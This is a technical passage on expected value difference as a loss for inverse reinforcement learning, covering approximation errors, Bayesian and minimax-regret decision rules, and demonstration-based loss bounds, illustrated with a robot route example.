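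A planner can stop improving while its policy is still far from optimal. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of about 50 states in which random actions are more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. An agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then it receives no reward, and any sensible estimate of the policy gradient is zero. If both the benchmark and the evaluated policy came from this kind of training, the computed EVD would be about zero, even though both policies would be very poor.

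Stopping value iteration early can cause the opposite error. After one sweep in the table above, the start cell still has a value of 0. Subtracting the short route's value from 0 gives 0.855, which is more than the true loss. A safer benchmark is the exact value of the policy that is greedy with respect to the unfinished values. The error can then only make the EVD too small.

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) bounds how far the benchmark can fall short. Suppose the benchmark is the *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. If the estimates are within ε of Q* for every state and action, the benchmark's loss from any state is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

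If the greedy policy chooses action b over the best action a, then b's estimated Q-value is at least as high as a's. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so b's true Q-value is at most 2ε below a's. Every action loss is therefore at most 2ε, and by the performance difference identity, the total discounted loss over an infinite run is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The true EVD of any evaluated policy then lies between the computed loss and the computed loss plus 2ε/(1 − γ).

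With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20ε, which is often much larger than the actual loss. Under B, the two routes differ by 0.117, so any estimate with an error below 0.0585 is accurate enough to identify the better one. At ε = 0.05, the greedy policy therefore loses nothing, but the bound is 1. For estimates of V* instead of Q*, Singh and Yee prove a slightly tighter bound of 2γε/(1 − γ). Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

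These bounds also need ε, which depends on the unknown optimal values. We can replace it with the *Bellman residual*, the largest change that one more sweep of value iteration would make. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) bound the loss by 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the residual, which is 180 times the residual with γ = 0.9 and 19,800 times with γ = 0.99. These large factors are manageable for a table of values, because further sweeps shrink the residual. With γ = 0.9, about 110 sweeps shrink it by a factor of 100,000. We can't do the same for a neural network that estimates Q-values from images, because nobody can check the residual in every state.

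Q-values may be approximate even in a small simulator. In a driving experiment, Brown and Niekum used Q-learning, which estimates Q* from experienced transitions without needing a transition function. Their likelihood therefore depended on how well Q-learning had converged.

### Sampling noise and wrong models

When exact policy evaluation is impractical, researchers usually estimate a policy's value by running it many times and averaging the returns from these runs, called *rollouts*. The standard error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

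Rare events make this worse. On the short route, the robot falls into the hidden ditch from earlier once in a thousand runs, which lowers the return by 100. Under A, the short route is still optimal, with a true value of −0.46 and an EVD of 0. Suppose somebody knows the optimal value exactly but estimates the short route's value from 100 rollouts. About nine times in ten, no rollout includes a fall, so the average return is −0.36 and the estimated EVD is −0.1. If one rollout includes a fall, the average return is −1.36 and the estimated EVD is 0.9.

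Adding up action losses instead avoids this noise. The short route is the best action under A, so every rollout has a total action loss of zero, whether or not the robot falls. In general, the closer a policy is to optimal, the less this estimate varies. But it needs accurate Q*-values, so it replaces sampling noise with any error in those values.

If we choose the benchmark policy by estimating the values of several policies from rollouts and taking the highest, the chosen policy will tend to be one whose rollouts were lucky, so its estimate will be too high on average. Estimating its value again using only fresh rollouts removes this bias.

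Errors in the transition function affect both terms of the EVD. Suppose that in the robot's model it moves straight from the gravel to the goal, but in reality its wheels spin and it stays on the gravel half the time. The true gravel count is then 0.9/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.64, instead of 0.9. Under B, the short route's true value is about −1.145, and its true EVD is 0.632 instead of the computed 0.117. Under A, the computed value of the short route is also wrong, but the short route is optimal, so the same error appears in both terms and cancels. In general, the errors may not cancel, because the two policies can visit different states.

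A wrong model can also change which rewards count as candidates. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the set of rewards that make an expert's policy optimal. If rewards may depend on the state, the action and the time step, a small error in the transition probabilities changes this set only slightly. If rewards depend on the state alone, as in the robot's problem, a small error can change the set by a large amount.

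In one example, the expert's action leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half and to a bad state otherwise. If the estimated probability is slightly below one half, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour are no longer higher in the good state. An EVD computed from these rewards may be arithmetically correct and still measure the policy against the wrong preferences.

### When nobody can compute the optimal value

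Atari games are a standard test for agents that learn from images. Exact planning is infeasible in these games, and finding a good policy for even one reward takes a long training run. Brown and colleagues report that standard Bayesian IRL needs more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor to produce a single sample from the posterior, so 100,000 samples would take over a century on one processor.

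Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids the planning by using a different likelihood. Somebody ranks pairs of demonstrations, and the model assumes that demonstration j beats demonstration i with probability

exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

where R(i) is the total reward of demonstration i under the candidate. This needs only the rewards along the recorded paths, and no Q-values at all. Before sampling, a neural network learns 64 features from the demonstrations, partly through tasks such as predicting the action between two consecutive frames. The features then stay fixed, and only their weights vary during sampling. With 12 demonstrations and all 66 pairs ranked, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

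Bayesian REX is faster than Bayesian IRL but relies on ranked demonstrations. In small grid worlds where both methods were practical, Bayesian REX with more than five ranked, imperfect demonstrations did about as well as Bayesian IRL with the same number of optimal ones. When both had more than five optimal demonstrations and no human rankings, Bayesian IRL was significantly better.

Computing the EVD still requires planning, even though the new likelihood removes planning from the inference, because each sampled reward has its own optimal value and finding it would mean training another agent. Brown and colleagues instead bound the value of the evaluated policy. They multiply its feature counts by each sampled weight vector, sort the results, and report the 5th percentile. Under the posterior, the policy's value is at least this high with probability 95%.

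This bound is hard to interpret because it has no benchmark. For the driving game Enduro, a good human demonstration had a bound of −113.2. That could mean the player drove badly, or that even the best driver would lose points under some of the sampled rewards. EVD separates these cases by subtracting the policy's value from the best possible value. Ranking policies by value and by EVD can also lead to different choices. In the two-route example, the short route has the better worst-case value (−0.855 against −1.026), but the long route has the smaller worst-case EVD (0.666 against 0.7695).

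Bounds on value can still reveal some bad policies. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out had a higher average value under the posterior than any of four trained policies, although its real score was zero. The 5th percentile of its value was −1557.1, far below theirs. The initial results for Breakout, a brick-breaking game, were less reassuring.

| Breakout policy | 5th percentile, original rankings | 5th percentile, two more ranked demonstrations | Average game score |
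|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Later training | 6.2 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | −370.2 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| Never releases the ball | 1.0 | −13.5 | 0.0 |

With the original rankings, the best player had by far the lowest bound, and the policy that never released the ball had a higher bound than one that scored. Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings contained little evidence about skilled play because the best demonstration had scored only 32. After they added a run of the best player, ranked above the others, and a run of the idle policy, ranked below them, the bounds matched the game scores. Using EVD on the original samples would probably not have fixed the ordering, since the fault was in the sampled rewards.

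Even here, we can compute a lower bound on the EVD from a library of trained policies. We compute each policy's feature counts once. Then, for any sampled reward, the bound is the highest value of any policy in the library minus the value of the evaluated policy. A large bound reliably shows that the evaluated policy loses a lot of value under that reward, but a small one may only mean that the library contains nothing better.

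*Successor features*, which are feature counts for each starting state and first action, can tighten this limit. They give the Q-values of every library policy under any weights, so a new policy can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. This combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library and requires no further training. Its value under each reward still has to be found by policy evaluation or rollouts.

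The variational method of Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) could make the computation more direct, because it places the uncertainty on Q* rather than on the reward. Each sample from its approximate posterior is a complete set of optimal Q-values for some reward, so the largest Q-value in each state is the optimal value of that state, and no planning is needed. Using the performance difference identity, we can then estimate the EVD by running the evaluated policy, recording the states and actions, and adding up the discounted action losses under each sampled Q-function. The same rollouts can be used for every sample. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the approximate posterior, and they are least reliable in states that the evaluated policy visits but the demonstrator never did.

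## Why use it as the loss when the true reward is unknown?

Scoring a policy by EVD takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to find an optimal policy for each candidate reward. It could use less computation by comparing reward weights, checking how often it agrees with the demonstrator, or using each route's value without subtracting it from the optimal value.

The argument for doing the extra planning is that people want a policy to perform well under the true reward. Accurate weights or a close resemblance to the demonstrator help only if they improve that performance. Since any candidate reward could be the true one, the loss should measure performance under each of them.

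Raw values under different candidate rewards are not comparable. Suppose the start cell had its own feature and one candidate put a reward of −5 on it. Both routes would lose 5 under that candidate, but the demonstrator's softmax probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on differences between Q-values. A score based on raw values would therefore depend on the −5, even though no demonstration could confirm or rule it out.

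Subtracting the optimal value under each candidate reward removes any constant that the candidate adds to the value of every policy. The remainder is the loss a robot could have avoided if it had known the reward.

Other benchmarks would also remove the constant, but they can favour one policy. The appendix of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes this problem for an agent that chooses the action with the best worst-case reward over a set of sampled weights. If there are two actions and we shift the features so that the second scores 0 under every weight vector, the agent takes the second unless the first is better under every vector. The table applies the same idea to the two routes.

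| Subtracted from each value | Worst result, short route | Worst result, long route | Better worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.855 | −1.026 | Short |
| Value of the short route | 0 | −0.666 | Short |
| Value of the long route | −0.7695 | 0 | Long |
| Optimal value | −0.7695 | −0.666 | Long |

Whichever route is the benchmark wins, because it scores 0 against itself under every candidate reward. A hospital might want this if it has a trusted protocol and will change it only for something better under every candidate. Without such a default, the optimal value is the more neutral benchmark.

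Researchers use the same gap in related problems such as reward-free exploration, which Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) describe in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* In that problem, a learner explores an environment before it is given the reward. It succeeds if, with high probability, the policy it computes after learning the reward has a gap of at most ε, even for the worst possible reward. The robot's problem is harder in one respect, because it must choose its policy before it learns the reward.

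### Comparing weights or actions instead

The distance between the estimated and true weights does limit the loss. Suppose the robot plans with estimated weights ŵ and gets policy π̂, while the true weights are w and the best policy is π*. Its loss is w·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)). Since π̂ is optimal under ŵ, the product ŵ·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) is at most 0, and subtracting it can't make the expression smaller. So

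EVD(π̂, w) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂))

If the weights are nearly right and the feature counts are bounded, the loss must be small. The reverse doesn't hold, and weight error and value loss can disagree badly. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured both in grid worlds where they knew the true weights. In a 24 × 24 grid with 36 weights, maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for a reward that separates the demonstrator's policy from all others by a wide margin, came within 0.85 of the true weights but lost 10.74 in value. MaxEnt was 6.05 away and lost only 0.33. Some of MaxEnt's distance may come from scale, since doubling every weight moves the estimate without changing the policy. Choi and Kim attributed MMP's poor policies to the small amount of training data.

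A good reason to care about the weights anyway is that the available policies may change. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare outcomes of a transplant system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. The outcomes a policy can achieve depend on the patients, donor supply and clinical practice, all of which change. The researchers therefore asked about hypothetical outcomes and tried to recover the weights themselves, so that the result could also guide future policies.

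The robot faces the same problem. If it plans with C when B is true, it loses nothing, because the long route is optimal under both. If the long route had a third paved cell, the robot would still take the long route, but the short route would be better under B, so the robot would lose about 0.10.

Zilberstein and colleagues, however, judged their final policy by the fraction of the hindsight optimum it achieved. Under the utility function they had learned, their policy achieved 0.95 and the current US policy achieved 0.66. Such a ratio works when all values are positive and zero has a clear meaning. The robot's values are all negative, so under C the ratio would be 10 for the short route and 1 for the long route, giving the worse policy the higher score. Adding a constant to the reward would also change the ratio.

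Measuring loss by disagreement with the demonstrator's actions doesn't require a reward, but it makes the demonstrator's mistakes part of the target. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* points out that methods which keep the learned policy close to the demonstrator's are almost certain to do neither much better nor much worse than the demonstrator. Its experiments used demonstrators that followed the softmax rule, and scored each policy by its total shortfall from the optimum under the demonstrator's preferences. Policies optimised for the inferred preferences did significantly better than the demonstrators. In the two-route example with β = 1, a demonstrator whose true reward is C takes the short route 32% of the time. A robot that matches this frequency has an EVD of 0.24, while one that always takes the long route has an EVD of 0.

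### Averaging over the posterior

With a posterior over rewards, the obvious way to get one number is to average the EVDs. At probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the short route has an average loss of

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.117 + 0.1 × 0.7695 ≈ 0.112

and the long route has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.666 ≈ 0.400. The short route wins easily, although it is the wrong choice under two of the three candidates.

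Finding the policy with the smallest average looks hard, but the problem reduces to ordinary planning. Write R̄ for the mean reward, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their posterior probabilities. Then

E[EVD(π, R)] = E[V*_R] − E[V^π_R] = E[V*_R] − V^π_R̄

The last step holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the smallest average EVD is the one with the highest value under the mean reward.

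The mean reward in the example has weights (−0.455, −0.545). Under this reward, the short route is worth about −0.490 and the long route about −0.778. The difference of 0.288 equals the difference between the two average losses.

This result makes planning easier but weakens the case for EVD. Subtracting the optimal values changes the size of the average loss but not the ranking of the policies, so a robot that only has to minimize average loss can ignore this benchmark and solve a single planning problem. *Inverse Reward Design* raises the related objection that planning with the mean reward discards all the information about uncertainty, so it uses worst-case planning instead.

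Ramachandran and Amir define policy loss as the p-norm of the gaps in all states. They state that the mean reward's optimal policy minimizes the expected policy loss for every p, but their proof works only for p = 1. The proof shows that this policy has the smallest expected gap in each state. When p = 1, the norm is the sum of the gaps, so the policy also minimizes the expected norm. For larger p, the norm is not a sum of the gaps, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

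A counterexample shows that it can be false. Suppose two rewards, X and Y, are equally likely, and the robot can turn left or right at each of two junctions before the run ends. The losses are as follows.

| Choice | Loss under X | Loss under Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First junction, right | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second junction, left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second junction, right | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

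The best policy under the mean reward turns left at both junctions. Under either reward, it loses 1 at one junction and 0 at the other, so its norm is 1 for every p. If the robot instead turns right at the second junction, it loses nothing under X, but under Y it loses 1 at the first junction and 1.1 at the second. With p = 1, this policy is worse, with an average norm of 1.05. The average falls to 0.74 with p = 2, and to 0.55 if only the largest gap counts, because both losses now occur under the same reward and a norm with p above 1 counts them as less than their sum.

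The theorem holds for EVD because EVD averages the gaps over starting states, which is a weighted version of the p = 1 case. The theorem does not extend to measures of the tail of the loss, such as value-at-risk.

It also takes the scale of each candidate as given. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions made by averaging over uncertain utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented. Subtracting the optimum doesn't fix the scale. With the tenfold gravel feature from earlier and the same posterior, the average loss becomes 0.626 for the short route and 0.624 for the long one, so the robot would switch to the long route because a unit of measurement changed.

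### The case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim recommend planning with the single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They object to the mean reward because it averages over the whole reward space, including infinitely many rewards that don't fit the demonstrations. The optimal policy for the mean reward may therefore not fit the demonstrations either.

Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is optimal everywhere. The learner sees this action taken in every state and has to infer the two end rewards, knowing that both lie between 0 and 1. The prior for each is normal, centred on the true value with variance 1. Planning with the most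 probable reward gives the correct policy. Planning with the posterior mean gives the wrong action in the leftmost state, or in two states if the prior is uniform.

The prior explains much of this. Confining the two normal distributions to the range from 0 to 1 leaves their peaks at the true values of 0.1 and 1 but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Before any demonstration, the most probable reward is therefore exactly right, while the mean reward gives the two ends nearly equal value. If rewards varied as this prior implies, returning to the left end could be a sensible hedge. The theorem guarantees the smallest average loss over the posterior, which may not be the smallest loss under a particular reward.

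The likelihood also affects whether the mean reward fits the demonstrated policy. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them does too. If the posterior included only rewards that fit the demonstrated policy, the mean would also fit it. The mean can fail to fit only because the softmax rule allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. In the chain, the demonstrator never makes one, and a larger β would reduce the probability of the rewards that cause the mean to fail.

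Choi and Kim also found an advantage for MAP estimation when they compared it with Ramachandran and Amir's sampled mean in grid worlds. When both methods used the Gaussian prior that had generated the weights, MAP had the lower loss in all four problems with results for both. In one problem its loss was 0.16 against 2.21, but the other gaps were small (0.45 against 0.54, for example). With a uniform prior, MAP had the lower loss in three of the four. These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about the exact mean of a correct posterior. The sampler only approximates the mean, and the demonstrations came from an expert who made none of the mistakes that would occur under the softmax rule.

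MAP does worse when the most probable reward has less than half the posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir argue that posteriors in IRL usually have several peaks, which makes the highest one a poor summary. Suppose the robot's posterior were 0.4 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.35 for C. Planning with A gives the short route, with an average loss of 0.299. The long route, which is best under B and C, has an average loss of 0.266.

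For someone who trusts the posterior, the mean is the better basis for a decision. MAP makes more sense in practice when sampling is slow or when the likelihood overstates how often the demonstrator errs.

### What knowing the reward would be worth

The average loss has a second meaning. Suppose somebody offers to tell the robot the true reward before it sets off. It would then take the short route under A and the long route under B and C, for an average value of

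0.6 × (−0.36) + 0.3 × (−0.513) + 0.1 × (−0.0855) ≈ −0.378

Without this information, the robot's best choice is the short route, which is worth about −0.490 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.112, the same as the average EVD of the short route. Decision theorists call this the *expected value of perfect information*. It is the most reward the robot should give up for an answer to any question about the reward.

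The average EVD of any policy splits into two parts:

E[EVD(π, R)] = (E[V*_R] − V*_R̄) + (V*_R̄ − V^π_R̄)

The first part is the value of information, which is the same for every policy. The second is the loss from choosing a policy other than the best one for the mean reward. For the long route, the two parts are 0.112 and 0.288. The robot can avoid the 0.288 immediately by changing its route, but it can avoid the 0.112 only by learning more about the reward. A good policy can therefore have a high average EVD if the robot knows little about the reward when choosing it.

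The first part can't be negative, because the optimal value is a *convex* function of the reward, as Choi and Kim also prove. Each policy's value is linear in the reward, and the optimal value is the largest of these values. A maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that its value at an average of several rewards is no higher than the average of its values at those rewards. EVD subtracts a linear function from a convex one, so it is also convex in the reward.

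An EVD calculated from the mean reward is therefore never higher than the average EVD, and it is too low by exactly the value of information. It is 0.288 instead of 0.400 for the long route, and 0 for the short route, because the short route is optimal under the mean reward.

Other point estimates can err in either direction. Under A, the most probable reward, the long route has an EVD of 0.666, well above its average of 0.400. But whichever single reward a learner plans with, the resulting policy has an EVD of zero under that reward. This is true however many demonstrations the learner has seen, even none, so the zero isn't evidence that the policy is good.

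### Guarding against the worst candidate

Sometimes there is no posterior over rewards, or none that anyone trusts. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) assume only a set of feasible rewards, which might come from a user's rough bounds, answers to questions or observed behaviour. They choose the policy that minimises the largest EVD over that set, a rule called *minimax regret*. They trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

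Most earlier work on robust planning instead used *maximin*, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. For the robot, maximin picks the short route and minimax regret picks the long one.

Here the benchmark does change the choice. The short route does worst under candidate C, where it is worth −0.855 although the robot could have had −0.0855. The long route does worst under candidate A, where even the best route is worth −0.36. Under maximin, this unavoidable −0.36 counts against the long route.

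The problem gets worse if one candidate gives every policy a low value. Suppose we add a fourth candidate equal to B except for a reward of −5 in the start cell. The short route is now worth −5.63 at worst and the long route −5.513, so a maximin robot switches to the long route. If the fourth candidate is instead A with the same −5, the robot goes back to the short route. Each time, the new candidate alone determines the choice, while the worst EVDs stay at 0.7695 and 0.666. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this focus on the lowest payoffs, however low they are, as a central objection to maximin. They show that the standard axioms for maximin require it only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. When some states are always worse than all the others, a rule that ignores those states also satisfies the axioms.

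Maximin is still reasonable when the absolute level of reward matters in itself. If a return below −1 means that the battery has run out and the robot is stranded, that outcome is just as bad when every other route would have stranded it too. Rewards inferred from behaviour rarely have a fixed zero, so their absolute level is rarely meaningful in this way.

Both rules can do better by randomising. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, its EVD is 0.666(1 − q) under A and 0.7695q under C. Both are about 0.357 at q ≈ 0.46, where the loss under B is much smaller. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) similarly finds that when the data can't show whether a treatment helps, randomising balances the worst-case regrets of the two possible mistakes. A maximin robot would also randomise, but with q ≈ 0.66, where the discounted amounts of paving and gravel are equal.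 The policy is then worth −0.59 under all three candidates, and its worst EVD is about 0.504.

Regan and Boutilier's general guarantee is that if a policy's largest EVD is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever feasible reward is true. However, a policy chosen for this guarantee can have a higher average loss. The randomised policy has an average EVD of about 0.266 under the posterior, compared with 0.112 for always taking the short route.

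They find the minimax policy by alternating between two steps. The first finds the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over a short list of rewards. The second searches the whole feasible set for the reward under which that policy loses most. If this loss is larger than the policy's loss under every reward on the list, they add the new reward and repeat. With only A on the list, the robot takes the short route and loses nothing under A. The search then finds C, under which that route has a loss of 0.7695. With A and C on the list, the robot randomises as above, and no candidate reward gives a loss above 0.357, so the procedure stops.

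Convexity helps here because a convex function over a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. B lies on the straight line between A and C, so including it, or any other reward between them, doesn't change the worst case. In larger problems there are too many corners to list, and finding the worst reward becomes the slow step. Regan and Boutilier could solve this step exactly only for small MDPs, but an approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Their related paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, uses the set of policies that are optimal for at least one feasible reward, since only these can serve as the benchmark.

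They also compared the two rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, using a simulated user's answers to narrow the feasible set. The minimax regret policies had a much lower loss under the true reward than the maximin policies. That measure favors minimax regret, which is designed to limit this loss. But the best regret-based procedure also guaranteed a higher worst-case value than the maximin procedures, except very early on. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to its better questions, so the result only partly reflects the choice of policy.

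Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found a similar advantage when the environment was uncertain instead of the reward. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A policy that always runs to the corner has a high average return, even though it fails whenever the cheese is somewhere else. They prove that training for average return can produce such a policy if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. By contrast, a policy within ε of the minimax regret solution is within ε of optimal for any mixture of the same mazes.

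That guarantee depends on the mouse seeing which maze it is in, which lets one policy be optimal in all of them. The robot can't see which reward is true, and until it learns more, no policy can bring its worst-case loss below 0.357.

### When an unused option changes the choice

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose a gate opens and the robot can now cross one cell of lawn at time 1. Lawn has a weight of −0.2 under A, −1 under B and −1.3 under C, and the other weights don't change. The lawn route is worth −0.18, −0.9 and −1.17, which makes it the best route under A and the worst under B and C.

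| Route | EVD under A | EVD under B | EVD under C | Worst EVD | Worst EVD before the gate opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.18 | 0.117 | 0.7695 | 0.7695 | 0.7695 |
| Long | 0.846 | 0 | 0 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.387 | 1.0845 | 1.0845 | – |

Before the gate opened, a robot that used minimax regret without randomising took the long route. Now it takes the short route, although neither route has changed and it never crosses the lawn. If the robot randomises, the change is smaller. Its probability of taking the short route rises from 0.46 to 0.59, and it still never crosses the lawn.

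Many decision theorists consider this irrational. If a diner prefers soup to salad, learning that the kitchen also serves fish shouldn't make them order the salad. This principle is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Maximin satisfies it in this case because the value of a route doesn't depend on what other routes exist.

The lawn is arguably relevant, since it changes how much the robot could have gained under A. That is a good reason for the losses to rise, but it doesn't fully explain the reversal. Opening the gate adds 0.18 to each existing route's loss under A, and the ranking changes only because A is the worst candidate for the long route and not for the short one.

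Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, instead uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity, where the decision-maker has no settled probabilities. On this reading, the robot reverses its choice because it has no posterior, not because it reasons badly. This explains what kind of decision-maker would choose this way, but someone who finds the reversal unacceptable can still reject the rule.

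Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tries to repair minimax regret. He lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and notes that none of the common rules has all of them. His iterated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and he gives examples to show that those conditions are necessary.

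Averaging avoids the reversal. Adding the lawn route raises the average EVD of both existing routes by 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108, to about 0.220 and 0.508, so the difference between them stays at 0.288. The objection therefore applies to the worst-case rule, not to EVD itself, although the size of an EVD always depends on the available policies.

In a fixed MDP, the states and actions determine which policies are available. If the benchmark is instead the best policy in a library of trained agents, adding an agent that nobody would deploy may change which of the others has the smallest worst-case loss. An engineer who uses minimax regret this way should therefore decide which agents the library includes before comparing policies.

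## How can the loss be bounded from demonstrations alone?

Brown and Niekum describe a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Anyone planning to use the policy would first want an upper bound on its EVD, and they would have to find it without knowing the true reward.

The earliest bounds assume the worst possible reward weights. They need no posterior over rewards, but they are often too loose to help with a decision. Brown and Niekum get a much tighter bound by sampling from the posterior, so its reliability depends on the posterior's assumptions.

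### Assuming the worst weights

Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and has feature counts μ*. The evaluated policy's loss is w·(μ* − μ(π)), and the only unknown is w. Since the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, we can think of them as a budget. The loss is largest when the whole budget goes to the feature whose counts differ most, so

EVD(π, w) ≤ maxᵢ |μ*ᵢ − μᵢ(π)| = ‖μ* − μ(π)‖∞

Abbeel and Ng had used the straight-line distance between the two vectors, which is never smaller than the largest difference in any one count. If the demonstrator takes the short route and the robot takes the long one, the counts differ by (−1.71, 0.9), so the bound is 1.71, compared with 1.93 for the straight-line distance. The loss reaches 1.71 when the weights are (−1, 0), which put the entire penalty on paving. Under the three candidate rewards, the long route loses at most 0.666.

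If the robot copies the demonstrator, the bound is 0, which is right only if the demonstrator is optimal.

In practice, the learner also has to estimate μ* by averaging discounted features along recorded paths. It therefore needs whole paths from representative starting states, while a Bayesian learner can use isolated state-action pairs.

Without a limit on the weights, the worst-case loss may not help in choosing a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers a learner that must act in a new environment after watching an expert in an old one. If the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour can be arbitrarily large, then in some problems every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so minimax regret cannot rank the policies.

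### How many demonstrations do the older guarantees need?

Abbeel and Ng also asked how many recorded paths the learner needs for a good estimate of μ*. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, each feature count lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m independent numbers in this range misses its expected value by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). With k features, the probability that any of them misses by more than τ is at most k times as large. Setting this probability to δ and solving for τ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated count is within

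(1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2k/δ) / 2m)

of the true one. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations.

To get a guarantee for the learned policy, Abbeel and Ng allow half of the total error ε for estimating the counts and half for the algorithm's failure to match them. They measure both with the straight-line distance, which can be √k times the largest single error. The number of demonstrations that suffices is therefore

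m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid the factor k by working with the largest single error. If planning is exact and the features describe the reward fully, their condition is approximately

m ≥ 18 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

This requires fewer demonstrations when there are more than nine features. Syed and Schapire believed that their analysis also applied to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

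Their own algorithm treats learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. The learner tries to do as well as it can, relative to the expert, under the weights that are worst for it. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, the learner can sometimes beat the expert whatever the exact weights are, by encountering more of every good feature and less of every bad one. Like Abbeel and Ng's result, this guarantee is relative to the expert, so it bounds the EVD only if the expert is optimal.

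Brown and Niekum rearranged Syed and Schapire's condition to find the guaranteed ε for a fixed number of demonstrations. In grid worlds with eight features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, they report a bound of 142.59 from one demonstration and 47.53 from nine. But γ and the scale of the weights limit the EVD of any policy in these grids to at most 10, so both bounds hold for every policy. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it would take 204 demonstrations to bring it below 10.

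For eight features, the formula in Brown and Niekum's appendix gives about 102 and 34 instead of the reported figures, but these are also above 10. Part of the excess comes from how the proofs split the error. For a policy that reproduces the estimated feature counts exactly, the Hoeffding error alone limits the loss to 17.0 after one demonstration and 5.7 after nine. The limit of 5.7 excludes some policies but is still more than half of the largest possible loss.

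### Using the posterior instead

Brown and Niekum replace the worst weights with weights that are probable given the demonstrations. They sample N rewards from the posterior and compute the evaluated policy's EVD under each, which requires planning for every sampled reward. They then sort the results from smallest to largest as Y₁, …, Y_N.

They bound the *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level α, a measure from finance. It is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the 950th smallest loss is an estimate of the VaR, but it is too low about half the time because the samples may include too few rewards with large losses. Brown and Niekum therefore use a larger sampled loss, chosen to be at least as large as the true VaR with probability 1 − δ.

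To find the right position, call the true VaR ν and suppose that the losses vary continuously. Each independent sample then falls below ν with probability α, so the number K of samples below ν follows a binomial distribution. The jth value is at least ν when no more than j − 1 samples fall below ν. This gives

P(ν ≤ Y_j) = P(K ≤ j − 1) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ(1 − α)^{N−i}, with the sum running from i = 0 to j − 1

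where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. We want the smallest j for which the sum is at least 1 − δ.

Brown and Niekum approximate the binomial distribution by a normal one with the same mean and variance, which leads to

j = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, this is 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, so they would report the 961st value. The exact sum gives that value a confidence of 94.0%, slightly less than promised, and the 962nd a confidence of 95.7%. The discrepancy arises because their sum runs up to j instead of j − 1. Replacing −½ with +½ in the formula corrects it in this case.

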